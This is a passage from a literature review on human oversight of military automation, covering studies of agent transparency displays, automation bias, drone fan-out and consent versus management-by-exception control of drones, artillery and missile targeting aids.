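Loss of engagement better fits the results of the high-ability group in the convoy. An operator with too little to do may keep looking at the screen but take in less of it. Pupils were smallest in the fully autonomous condition, which could mean either lower mental load or less interest, and Wright and colleagues suggest boredom as a possible reason for the lower workload ratings. Blink rate, the number of fixations and the time spent on the cameras hardly differed between the two automated conditions, but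 these are averages for all participants and could hide a loss of attention among the most able.

A ceiling effect, where people already score too high to improve much, may explain why RoboLeader did not raise the high-ability group's situation awareness. That group answered more than four of the five questions correctly without RoboLeader. Operators missed about a third of the targets even with RoboLeader's help, so a ceiling effect can't explain the detection results.

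Finally, these were small experiments. With about 30 participants, a real improvement of a few percentage points in detection could easily go unnoticed.

### Does higher autonomy make failures worse?

The RoboLeader studies leave open what happens when a highly autonomous agent fails. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues addressed this in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments from various fields. While the system worked properly, performance improved and workload tended to fall as automation increased. When it failed, people who had relied on more automation performed worse and had lower situation awareness. The harm was most likely when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action.

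Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, a literature review, applies the idea to people working with robots.

RoboLeader crosses that line when it proposes a detour instead of just reporting a hazard. Its results match the meta-analysis's favourable findings, with faster missions in 2010, more trapped trucks in 2011 and lower workload in 2013. None of the four experiments found the overall loss of situation awareness that the meta-analysis would predict. The unfavourable findings remain largely untested for RoboLeader, because the experiment with planted errors varied the frequency and type of the agent's failures, but not how much it did by itself.

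Jamieson and Skraaning dispute that the pattern holds outside the laboratory. They studied professional operators in a realistic simulation of a nuclear power plant and did not find the expected trade-off between benefits in routine operation and problems when automation fails. Experienced crews can fall back on procedures, colleagues and years of practice, unlike participants with an hour's training. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the plant study was not a proper test because it lacked a measure of routine performance, assessed situation awareness poorly and may have had too few participants to detect the effect.

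RoboLeader's participants were paid local residents, so the meta-analysis is probably the better guide to how they would have coped with a failure. The plant study may better reflect how a trained military crew would cope. Lowering the level of autonomy might not prevent either group from accepting wrong advice. Wright and colleagues cite experiments by Manzey, Reichenbach and others in which people acted on wrong advice about equally often at different levels of autonomy.

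## Choosing between two recommended plans for uncrewed vehicles

RoboLeader gave its operator one plan to accept or change. In another set of experiments, the software proposed two plans and ranked them, and the operator had to notice when the lower-ranked plan was better.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had participants defend a base with uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. For each mission, a software agent offered Plan A, its first choice, and Plan B. In three out of eight missions, Plan A was wrong because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent. Before each mission, participants received four messages, two of which mattered for the choice.

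Each participant completed 24 missions, eight with each of three displays. The displays follow the SAT model, which divides the information an agent can show into its plan, its reasons and its predictions. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes the displays and gives the rates of correct acceptance.

| Display | What the operator saw | Right plans accepted |
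|---|---|---|
| Plan only | The vehicle and its task, such as a boat searching a sector | About 76% |
| Plan and reasons | Also how speed, coverage and vehicle capabilities affected the ranking, in text and as a wheel with a wedge for each factor | 87% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | Also what the agent was unsure of, with see-through wedges and a note such as one on the unknown effect of fog on speed | 89% |

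Barnes and colleagues report that operators also accepted fewer wrong plans with the two fuller displays. Response time did not increase, nor did workload, which they measured with the NASA-TLX and eye tracking. Trust ratings rose only when the display included uncertainty.

The gain in correct acceptances matters because it lowers the break-even point (described in the first section), which is the share of wrong plans an operator must catch to do better than always choosing Plan A. When Plan A is right 62.5% of the time, that share is 40% with the plan-only display and 22% when reasons are also displayed.

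The reasons probably helped because operators could see which factors the agent had considered. Suppose the agent recommends a boat, and the operator learns from a message that the commander wants a quiet approach. With only the plan on the screen, the operator has to guess whether the agent considered noise. If the display lists speed and coverage but not noise, the operator has grounds to overrule the recommendation.

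Each participant saw three wrong plans per display, so an individual's rate of correct rejection could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. The third display also combined predictions with uncertainty, so it is unclear which of the two raised trust.

### Whether to show uncertainty

Stowers and others separated predictions from uncertainty in a follow-up. All three of their displays gave reasons. The second added predictions, such as which drone would arrive first, and the third added the agent's uncertainty and how the agent had handled it. In Bhaskara's example, the agent didn't know how long a search would take and assumed that the missing man would be found quickly.

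Operators did best when they saw the uncertainty. According to Barnes and colleagues, the improvement was clearest in correct rejections, although correct acceptances followed the same trend. Operators can test an assumption that is written on the screen. For example, if an intelligence report suggests that the man is hiding, the assumption of a quick search no longer holds, and the plan may fail.

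The extra information did not significantly raise trust this time, and it lowered usability ratings. Bhaskara notes that the early report on the experiment gave no statistics for correct acceptances, so it's hard to say how large or reliable that part of the gain was. The fuller displays may also have slowed responses. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed two base-defence experiments of this type in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* and reported slower responses in one.

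In experiments by Selkowitz and others with a small robot that accompanies an infantry squad, showing the robot's predictions improved participants' situation awareness and trust, but adding information about its uncertainty did not improve them further. Participants watched the robot and had no plan to reject, so they had less use for a warning that the robot might be wrong.

### One mission in the Western Australian task

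Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues (2021), whose experiment van de Merwe and colleagues summarise, gave participants a simpler choice, between two vehicles that could search an area. Participants compared the vehicles on travel time, search time and fuel, and chose more accurately when the software showed more of its reasoning. Researchers at the University of Western Australia have since run a series of experiments with a similar task, and consulted Australia's defence science agency on the displays.

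*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent version of this task. An aerial picture shows a search area, two vehicles and the path each would take. Each vehicle has scores for time to arrive, how easily others could detect it and fuel consumption, and lower scores are better. A panel shows the weight of each score for that mission. The right choice is the vehicle whose better scores carry more total weight.

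The picture also shows four symbols for conditions such as rain, along with which score each condition affects and by how much. A condition counts only if it lies on a vehicle's path. Software called the Recommender uses this information to propose one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B.

In the following made-up mission, a storm on the drone's path adds 10 minutes to its journey.

| Score | Weight | Drone | Ground vehicle | Better vehicle |
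|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to arrive | 40% | 20, or 30 with the storm | 26 | Ground vehicle, because of the storm |
| Discoverability | 40% | 30 | 35 | Drone |
| Fuel | 20% | 50 | 40 | Ground vehicle |

The ground vehicle wins by 60% to 40%. If the Recommender overlooks the storm, the drone appears to win by 80% to 20% and becomes Plan A.

With low transparency, the participant sees the recommendation and how the Recommender ranked the importance of the three scores. With high transparency, a table also shows which vehicle is better on each score, and bar charts show the final scores, the conditions the Recommender counted, and the amounts it added or subtracted. In the example, the drone's bar for time would be at 20 with no storm symbol above it. A participant who compared the chart with the map would see the mistake.

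The Recommender also sometimes made an error too small to change the answer. Without these errors, participants could have chosen Plan B whenever they spotted anything wrong.

### When the Recommender is wrong more or less often

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether transparency matters more when the software is less reliable. They divided 193 students and local residents into four groups, one for each combination of Recommender reliability (65% or 90%) and display transparency (medium or high). Each group worked through 120 missions. The medium display showed the final scores, and the high display also showed how the Recommender had calculated them. Participants had up to 60 seconds to choose a vehicle and judge whether the Recommender's information was accurate.

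The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, for which 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large.

| Average result | Medium transparency | High transparency | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right plan accepted and information judged correctly | 88% | 94% | 0.13 |
| Time for a correct decision | 18.0 s | 13.5 s | 0.15 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 57.6 | 53.0 | 0.02 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 60.3 | 64.8 | 0.02 |

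The gain in acceptances depended on the Recommender's reliability. With the medium display, the group with the less reliable Recommender did worse than the group with the more reliable one by 1.06 standard deviations, which is large by the usual convention (0.8 or more). With the high display, the two groups did not differ significantly. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency stopped people from rejecting good advice just because the software was often wrong.

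Their scoring makes that conclusion less certain. A participant who accepted the right plan but misjudged the accuracy of the information counted as a failure, as did one who rejected the plan. The medium display hid the calculation, so some failures may have been harmless errors that participants could not see. The pattern also held on 90 missions that were identical for all groups, so a different mix of missions doesn't explain it, but that check can't separate the two kinds of failure. Their "65% reliable" means the information was accurate in 65% of missions. The share of right plans was higher because some errors were harmless.

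Transparency had no overall effect on correct rejections. Among participants with the high-transparency display, those with the less reliable Recommender caught 76% of the wrong plans, while those with the more reliable one caught 65%, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. Participants with the medium display and the more reliable Recommender caught a similar share, 67%. The lower rate with the more reliable Recommender under the high display fits the worry in the first section that people check less as systems improve, but the evidence is modest because the test of whether reliability mattered more under one display than the other was not significant (p = 0.12). At 90% reliability, only 12 of the 120 missions contained an error of any kind.

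Participants' trust in the Recommender averaged 3.14 out of 5 for the more reliable version and 2.30 for the less reliable one. Showing its calculations did not increase their trust.

### Letting operators choose how much to see

If people skim a full display because it is always there, they might read it more carefully after asking for it. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two experiments with a Recommender that gave the right plan 80% of the time.

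In the first, 73 students completed 150 missions. The software set the transparency in 100 of them, half low and half high in random order, and the students chose it themselves in the other 50. They first studied each mission for six seconds without advice and rated its difficulty. After the software or the student set the transparency, the student had 24 seconds to pick a vehicle. A wrong choice reduced their cash bonus, especially on missions labelled high risk.

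The students asked for high transparency in 39% of the missions where they had a choice. Twelve never asked for it, and four always did. They asked for it on missions they had rated as harder (an average of 5.54 out of 10, against 3.86 for the others), but not significantly more often when the risk was high (40% against 37%). This is discouraging for a military system, although a smaller bonus is a weak stand-in for casualties. Earlier work with a similar task and the same kind of bonus had also found that higher risk made people check more.

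Letting students choose the level of transparency did not make their decisions more accurate. They accepted 88% of correct plans with low transparency, 92% with high transparency and 91% when they chose the level. Correct rejections were lowest with high transparency, but the differences were not significant. Students rated the workload higher after the missions in which they had to choose.

The second experiment removed the six-second preview and the risk labels and gave each type of display its own block of 50 missions. In the block with a choice, the 88 students started with low transparency and could click for more, which they did in 43% of missions. High transparency again raised correct acceptances compared with low transparency, by 0.46 standard deviations, and made correct decisions slightly faster (0.27). It did not change correct rejections. As in the first experiment, letting students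 choose did not improve accuracy over a fixed display.

Practice may matter more than choice. In the first block, students with high transparency were no better at telling right plans from wrong ones than students with low transparency. In the last block, after 100 missions, they were 0.60 standard deviations better. An experiment that ends after a few dozen missions could miss this difference.

Tatasciore and colleagues could not tell whether students decided better on the missions for which they asked to see more. Those missions were probably harder, so comparing them with the rest would be unfair.

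### Agreeing more and judging better

As the first section noted, accuracy can rise simply because operators accept more advice. Signal detection theory separates this tendency to agree from better judgement, using m (right recommendations accepted) and c (wrong ones caught):

sensitivity = z(m) − z(1 − c)

bias = −½ × [z(m) + z(1 − c)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Higher sensitivity means the operator is better at telling right plans from wrong ones. A more negative bias means a stronger tendency to agree.

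Suppose one operator accepts 88% of right plans and catches 70% of wrong ones, while a second accepts 92% and catches 62%. Both have a sensitivity of about 1.7, so they are about equally good at telling right plans from wrong ones. The second operator is more inclined to accept plans, with a bias of −0.55 compared with −0.33 for the first.

Something close to this happened in the first of the 2025 experiments. With high transparency, the students agreed more often, and their average bias moved from −0.30 to −0.48, a shift of 0.54 standard deviations. Transparency had no significant effect on sensitivity, the measure of how well they judged.

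The wider record is more favourable. Tatasciore and colleagues combined six of their group's experiments comparing low and high transparency, including the two from 2025. Across all six, high transparency improved sensitivity, shortened decisions, lowered workload and raised trust. It also made participants more inclined to agree with the recommendation. Sensitivity improved because participants accepted more correct plans, but they did not reject bad plans more often. This null result matters most if the purpose of oversight is to stop bad plans. All six experiments used versions of one task, so the result may not hold for other tasks.

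### What a review of 17 experiments adds

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments published up to January 2021 on transparency in safety-critical work. They found 17, about half of them military, and drew a more optimistic conclusion than the Australian results support.

Three experiments found that people accepted and rejected advice more accurately with more transparency. Another three found no difference, and none found a decline. The three positive results come from the two base-defence studies and the 2021 experiment by Bhaskara's team, all described above. The review therefore adds little independent evidence that transparency helps people choose between plans.

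Nine of the 17 experiments measured situation awareness. It improved overall in two and only for some levels, displays or measures in three, while the other four found no effect. Workload rose in two experiments and fell in four, and the rest that reported it found no difference. This supports the claim that operators can usually absorb the extra information, at least when the display is well designed. In one experiment with nuclear plant operators, the researchers put the information about the automation on separate screens, and the operators became worse at detecting problems in the plant.

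These counts give a study with ten participants the same weight as one with 176. In 12 of the 17 studies, the participants were not experts in the work they were simulating.

### When reasons help operators catch errors

Transparency improved correct rejections in the base-defence experiments but not in the Western Australian ones. One likely explanation is that operators in base defence could check the recommendation against separate evidence. The evidence against Plan A arrived in its own message, and the agent's reasons helped the operator see that the agent had not used it.

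To check a recommendation independently in the Australian task, participants had to go back to the map and compare the numbers. The high-transparency display made it tempting to skip this step, because it put a green border around the better vehicle on each score. When the Recommender miscalculated, the border could appear around the wrong vehicle, and a participant who read only the charts could see three graphs supporting a wrong plan. Participants decided faster with high transparency, which could mean that they checked more efficiently or that they checked less. Gegoff and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which from their data, and suggest tracking what participants look at.

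According to the review, airline pilots verified a planner's proposals less when they received more information about why it had recommended a diversion. In one of their two 2017 convoy experiments, Wright and colleagues found that operators accepted fewer wrong detours when the program gave a short reason, but that superfluous information worsened performance.

The frequency of errors may matter as much as their source. More than a third of first plans in the base-defence experiment were wrong, compared with a fifth in the 2025 experiments, which gave the base-defence participants a good reason to keep checking. None of these experiments held the error rate constant while varying whether the operator had independent evidence, so they do not separate the two explanations.

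Participants in the Australian experiments of 2023 and 2025 also had no other task while they decided. Tatasciore and colleagues cite earlier findings that transparency did not make up for the accuracy people lost when they had a second task or were under high time pressure.

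## Supervising several drones: approving each action or vetoing it

An operator supervising several drones has to leave the others unattended while helping one. The number of drones one person can supervise therefore depends on how long each can operate without help and how long it takes to help it.

### The fan-out estimate

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one person can control effectively. The usual estimate uses neglect time, which is how long a vehicle can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time, which is how long the operator takes to bring it back up.

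vehicles = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a drone can fly unattended for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help, one operator can supervise an estimated 120 ÷ 30 + 1, or 5, drones. After helping the first drone, the operator helps the other four in turn and returns to the first just as it needs attention again.

This schedule keeps the operator busy all the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, each drone takes 30 seconds out of every 150, or 20% of the operator's time, so four drones would take 80% and exceed that threshold.

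The estimate also assumes that a drone gets help as soon as it needs it. But two drones may need help at once, or the operator may not realise that one is in trouble. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the divisor. With 30 seconds of waiting, the estimate in the example becomes 120 ÷ (30 + 30) + 1, or 3 drones.

More autonomy should help, because an operator can approve a plan faster than they can make one. The table shows what happens if approval cuts the interaction time from 30 seconds to 10.

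| Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 s | 30 s | None | 5 |
| 120 s | 30 s | 30 s | 3 |
| 120 s | 10 s | None | 13 |
| 120 s | 10 s | 30 s | 4 |

Without waiting, faster approval adds eight vehicles. With waiting, it adds one.

Cummings and Mitchell measured how long drones waited for their operator in a simulated attack on air defences. Twelve people, nine of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four drones. Including the waiting time lowered the estimated number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software helped. The drop was 36% under management by exception, where the software armed or fired a weapon unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Operators' failure to notice that a drone needed them accounted for 63% of the waiting time in a quiet scenario and 72% in a busy one. Only three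 people used each version of the software, so these percentages are rough.

Even the corrected formula gives only an upper limit. It assumes identical drones that work independently, and it treats waiting time as fixed, although waiting probably grows with every drone added. It also leaves out the quality of the operator's decisions, so someone who clicks "accept" after five seconds without reading the proposal would have a fan-out of 25 in the example.

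### Fifteen aircraft or three

Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, tested how many drones one experienced military operator could handle, redesigning the displays between tests. They put the limit at 15 aircraft for an operator who only monitors their health and status, and at three for one who manages their missions and cameras.

In the health monitoring tests, five operators first compared 13 readings per aircraft with a paper checklist. With five aircraft, checking each one took five minutes, and the operators found the work exhausting within an hour. The researchers then had the software mark each reading as normal, a warning or a fault, and put all the aircraft on one screen. A check now took two minutes, and operators noticed most faults within about five seconds. When each aircraft appeared as a single icon on the map, they could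 supervise 15 to 17.

When operators used graphs of how the readings had changed to diagnose faults, they found the source in under five minutes in 95% of cases, compared with an average of 13 minutes before. But diagnosing faults took up their time, so the number of aircraft they could supervise fell again, to about ten.

Ten operators took part in the first camera tests. When following a vehicle through a city, they kept it locked in view 42% of the time with two linked drones, compared with 31% with a single drone. When they had to use three drones to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline, seven of the ten gave up before the scenarios ended.

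In a later test, all the drones watched the same building, and the operator had tools such as one that made a camera revisit a list of points automatically. One operator with three drones now missed 3% of the vehicles leaving the building, compared with 1% for a team of three. But the team had to coordinate, and it reported the same vehicle more than once in 25% of cases, compared with 8% for the single operator. The team also took 13 minutes to settle into the mission, while the single operator took 3.5. With four drones, single operators felt lost, and some ignored the fourth.

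The two limits differ because the software could check engine readings against their normal range but could not tell a suspicious vehicle from an ordinary one. The operator could therefore leave an aircraft alone until its icon changed, but somebody had to keep watching the video. In fan-out terms, a camera feed that needs constant watching has a neglect time near zero, which gives an estimate of one drone. Automatic tracking and revisiting raised that estimate slightly. The figure of 15 applies only to operators with no cameras or missions to manage, and even their results benefited somewhat from practice, since the same five people tested every version of the display.

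### Adding drones during a mission

In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, Planke, Lim and colleagues (2020) increased the load within a single mission. Five aerospace students searched for wildfires in a 30-minute simulation, starting with three drones and ending with more than six. Their average workload rating rose from 2.9 in the first ten minutes to 5.9 in the next ten and 7.8 in the last. Their ratings of their own situation awareness fell from 9.6 to 6.2 and then 4.

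The search area also grew, and the phases always came in the same order, so the number of drones was not the only thing that changed. The students gave both ratings after the mission, and nobody tested what they knew. Still, the work probably grows faster than the number of drones. Any two drones might get in each other's way or duplicate a search, and three drones form three such pairs while six form 15. The fan-out formula leaves this out because it treats the vehicles as independent.

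Planke's team also recorded brain activity and eye movements. A measure combining the two correlated at 0.73 with the backlog of maintenance tasks, such as drones low on fuel. The students' mouse clicks were a poor guide to overload because they increased after the first phase but then levelled off while the backlog kept growing.

The software could manage drones in groups, and the students who used this feature tended to keep better situation awareness. But Planke and colleagues also saw students fail to take over a drone when they needed to. Some were busy or overwhelmed, and others assumed the software would deal with the problem.

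### Consent compared with exception

In an experiment by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), operators searched for targets with up to four simulated drones. They controlled the drones manually, by consent (approving each automated action) or by exception (vetoing actions they disagreed with). The researchers varied the number of drones and the accuracy of the decision aid. Operators performed clearly better with control by consent than with either alternative. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) report that the imperfect aid was 95% accurate. They suggest that manual control did nothing to relieve the operators, while control by exception left them too uninvolved to step in when necessary.

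Later results are less clear. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, notes that a follow-up by Ruff and others found no difference. In Cummings and Mitchell's own strike simulation, users of the aid they considered closest to consent scored lowest during the busy scenario. Their scores were significantly lower than those of users with management by exception, and also lower than those of users with only a table or a timeline.

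This is weak evidence against consent, because the aid did not ask operators to approve attacks. It predicted when several drones would need attention at once and recommended delaying a strike, but operators still had to arm and fire every weapon by hand, which makes it Level 4 on the ten-level scale. Operators became absorbed in rearranging the schedule. When busy, they treated an unlikely clash 15 minutes away as being as important as a likely one five minutes away, and they neglected what their drones were currently doing.

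The simulation also tested whether operators would stop an attack when headquarters cancelled the target by text message. Operators destroyed eight cancelled targets, seven of them in the busy scenario. Operators using manual control or management by exception made this mistake more often than the others, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The operators using management by exception scored best on questions about what was happening, so general awareness did not prevent their mistakes. A coloured box warned them that a drone was about to fire, but the reason to stop it was in an earlier message. Cummings and Mitchell suspect that these operators became complacent, and advise against management by exception where a wrong action would have severe consequences, such as when weapons are involved.

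Rebensky's team ran a larger comparison, analysing results from 41 people, most of whom had little or no experience with drones. In each five-minute mission, four drones photographed people on the ground. Participants had to make sure that each person was correctly labelled as friendly, enemy or neutral, then choose a road without enemies for a convoy. The software missed two targets per mission and mislabelled two others, except in the manual condition, where it did no labelling.

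| Average result | Manual: participant labels | Advice: software suggests a label | Consent: software fills in the label, participant confirms | Veto: software labels, participant may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Participants who chose a wrong road | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

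Participants did significantly better on the first three measures under consent and veto than under manual control and advice, and consent and veto did not differ significantly from each other. Advice and consent differed only in whether the participant had to select the label, yet workload was almost seven points lower under consent.

The averages don't show how participants' checking differed between conditions. The more the software did, the more of its wrong labels participants left uncorrected. In the veto condition, they left the most uncorrected and found the fewest missed targets. According to the paper, the software alone would have got 22 of 26 targets right (84.6%). If the scores cover all 26, participants with a veto corrected a net of about one of the software's four errors per mission.

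The veto condition (Level 7) was also easier than management by exception, because the participant could correct a wrong map label later in the mission, whereas an operator can't undo a weapon's firing. Rebensky and colleagues recommend consent for identifying targets, though judging by their own figures, filling in the answer in advance already seems to let more errors through than only suggesting it.

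### Noticing the error in time

If operators mostly fail because they are looking elsewhere, software might help by directing their gaze. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested this with 25 students, most of them in military training. Each student commanded a simulated mission in which three drones scouted ahead of a convoy, reassigning drones and holding or rerouting the convoy when threats appeared. An eye tracker followed the students' gaze, and a message or flashing box appeared if they did not notice an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds. Each student did one trial with these cues and one without.

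The students scored higher with the cues (p = 0.013) on a measure that combined the convoy's condition, the mission time and the reporting of late strikes. But the improvement appeared only among students who did the trial without cues first. This could happen if practice and the cues helped about equally, because the two effects would add up when the cues came second and cancel out when they came first. Jei and colleagues call for a test with separate groups to rule out a practice effect. The cues did not significantly shorten the time students took to decide after an interruption.

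Cues of this type can point only to events the software has recognised. If the software recommends a wrong target because it has misinterpreted the evidence, it has no basis for flagging the recommendation as an error. The operator has to find the mistake and, under management by exception, as in the automatic mode of the Patriot air-defence system, must do so before the time limit expires.

Suppose the time limit for a veto is 30 seconds, checking a proposed action takes 10, and the operator looks at each drone once every 40 seconds. The operator must start checking within the first 20 seconds, which happens for half of the actions. If the operator recognises 80% of the wrong actions they check in time, they stop 40% of all wrong actions. With twice as many drones, they look at each one every 80 seconds and stop only 20%. An alarm would help, but not if the operator is halfway through a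 problem with another drone. Under management by consent, an operator who checks before clicking would still stop 80%, but with more drones, each would wait longer for approval.

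## Target and weapon recommendations in simulated command posts

In a command post, choosing a target and choosing the weapon to fire at it can be a single decision. Researchers have studied software that proposes such pairings in experiments with simple maps and fixed rules, so that every trial has a right answer. They can then compare people's decisions when the advice is right, wrong or absent.

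### Pairing artillery with enemy units

*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) used a "sensor to shooter" simulation, named after the step from detecting a target to firing at it. *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues, 2012) reused the task and describes its rules. A map shows three enemy units, three friendly battalions, six friendly artillery units and a headquarters. The participant has ten seconds to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and the artillery unit that should fire at it. Only artillery can fire, the target must be within 20 km, and the shortest distance takes priority. If two distances are equal, the unit closest to headquarters takes priority.

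Suppose enemy E1 is 9 km from artillery unit A2, and E2 is 6 km from A3. E3 is 4 km from a battalion but 15 km from the nearest artillery unit. Battalions can't fire, so the right recommendation is to target E2 with A3.

Eighteen people took part in the 2007 experiment and also had a secondary task to perform. They worked without help and with four kinds of aid. The information aid organised the data but left the comparison to the participant. The three decision aids proposed pairings and differed in how much choice they left the participant. The researchers set the aids' reliability at 60% or 80%.

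When the aids were right, participants decided faster than they did without help. At 80% reliability, errors by any of the three decision aids reduced accuracy more than errors by the information aid did. At 60% reliability, errors by either type of aid lowered performance. catlab's *Effects of individual differences in working memory on performance and trust* (2016), from a laboratory at Clemson University, cites earlier studies with the same pattern, known as the lumberjack effect. A reliability of 60% may also be too low for an aid to be worth having. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) cites work by Wickens and Dixon, who estimate that an aid may do more harm than good below about 70–75% reliability.

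The 2012 experiment shows how large the loss can be. Parasuraman and colleagues gave 100 young adults a version of the task with one recommended pairing and a button that displayed the distances behind it. Participants did 50 trials without an aid, 50 with an aid that was always right, and 200 with one that was right 80% of the time. The researchers had chosen two groups of 50 with different variants of a gene for an enzyme that affects dopamine levels in the brain.

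| Correct pairings | Low-enzyme group | High-enzyme group |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| Aid always right | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Aid 80% reliable, advice right | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Aid 80% reliable, advice wrong | 86.5% | 75.4% |

Both groups took longer to decide when the advice was wrong. On those trials, the high-enzyme group was slower and less accurate than the other group.

Parasuraman and colleagues ask for a replication before anyone uses the genetic result to select or train operators. They suspect working memory explains the result, but they didn't measure working memory. The accuracy figures are useful whatever the explanation, although participants chosen for two opposite genotypes may not be typical of operators.

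The high-enzyme group made errors on 24.6% of the trials with wrong advice and 17.5% of the trials with no advice, so the aid accounts for only about seven points of its error rate. The low-enzyme group did slightly better with wrong advice than with none. Participants always did the unaided trials first, so practice probably hides some of the harm from wrong advice in both groups.

Even the more susceptible group was more accurate overall with the aid. When the aid was 80% reliable, the group's accuracy across all trials was 87.6%, compared with 82.5% when working alone. Accuracy would have been 80% for someone who accepted every recommendation. Like the accuracy formula, though, this average treats every error as equally bad.

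### Status information or a recommendation

Crocoll and Coury (1990) gave participants help with identifying aircraft and deciding whether to engage them. One group received status information about the aircraft, a second received a recommendation and a third received both. Accurate help was useful to all three groups, but wrong recommendations did much more damage than wrong status information.

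Sarter and Schroeder (2001) found a similar problem among pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots given accurate advice did better than pilots without an aid, but those given wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that designers show status information instead of commands unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

These comparisons favour information aids partly because a person can still reach the right answer from wrong information, while a wrong recommendation always names a wrong pairing. If an information aid gives the distance from E1 to A2 as 10 km instead of 9, comparing the figures still gives the right answer, E2 and A3. The error matters only if it makes that distance look shorter than 6 km. A fair test would use only information errors that would mislead someone who compared the figures perfectly.

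Participants with an information aid also have more chances to notice an error, because they have to compare the distances to answer and may see that a figure doesn't match the map. The map stays on the screen with both kinds of aid, so a wrong pairing is easier to catch than one of RoboLeader's missed warnings, which gave the operator nothing to check.

### Redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight

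The US Navy faced this choice when it designed the controls for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that an operator can send to a new target after launch. Up to 128 missiles might fly in one strike. When a new target appeared, the operator would have to find the missiles that could reach it with enough fuel and the right warhead, then decide which one to divert from its original task.

Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested whether software should rank possible matches between missiles and targets. They gave 64 engineering students a paper table of missiles and targets that showed the time left to redirect each suitable missile. Each student solved one problem with this table alone and another with the computer's ranking added as circles, from white for a poor match to black for the best. For half the students, the computer's first choice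 was wrong because of intelligence that its algorithm could not take into account.

Students decided significantly faster with the ranking (p < 0.001), but not significantly more accurately (p = 0.222). They gave more wrong answers when the computer's first choice was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). A wrong first choice did not change how long they took, whereas wrong advice slowed people down in the artillery task. The students may have missed the conflict or resolved it quickly.

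This is only suggestive evidence of automation bias. Students who received a wrong ranking also had to work out what the intelligence meant for their choice, which may have made the problem harder. Cummings and Guerlain don't report how they compared with students who had the same intelligence but no ranking, which is the comparison needed here. They also used McNemar's test, which is meant for paired answers, even though the right and wrong rankings went to different students. They acknowledge that the result does not establish cause and effect.

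They still chose a cautious design for the next prototype, in which the software would remove every missile that could not do the job and let the operator choose among the rest, without a ranking. This automates the part of the decision with clear rules, such as whether a missile has enough fuel. Choosing between two suitable missiles may depend on information the algorithm doesn't have, such as a report that another target will soon appear.

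### How much of the matching operators hand over

Cummings's group later studied an earlier stage, in which planners assign missiles to missions before launch. *Human-Automation Collaboration in Complex Multivariate Resource Allocation Decision Support Systems* (Cummings and Bruni, 2010) compared three tools that split this work differently between planner and software. In tests with 20 US Navy personnel, none was clearly best across all measures. The first tool left the matching to the planner. The second let the planner set priorities for an automatic search and then edit the result. The third let the planner set fewer priorities and replaced the raw data with graphics.

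Planners performed about equally well with the first two tools and significantly worse with the third. The third tool reduced their control over the search and also hid the data, so either change could have caused the drop. If hiding the data caused it, the designers could keep the automatic search and restore the tables.

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied when people use the automatic search. They analysed results from 16 people, mostly MIT students, who had five minutes to match missiles to missions. In one of two scenarios, a message reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to replan. The odds of using the search more often were about twice as high in this scenario as in the other, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.16 to 3.42.

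Boussemart and colleagues attribute the increase to time pressure. But the reversed priorities also gave participants a second problem to solve, and someone who uses the search once per problem would use it twice. Giving participants the new priorities with plenty of time left would show how much of the increase came from the deadline.

The search's plans always met the fixed rules about warheads and navigation equipment, but they were usually not the best available. Some participants refused to use the search for that reason, and the researchers thought the change of orders affected these people most. The participant with the best result under time pressure considered the computer's plan good enough, ran the search after the new orders arrived and then changed the assignment of two missiles. Others said afterwards that they should have used the search but had been under too much pressure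 to think of it.

Scores did not differ significantly between the scenarios, so using the search more often was not a sign of bias here. For some participants, it would have been the better decision.

### Why people check a reliable aid less

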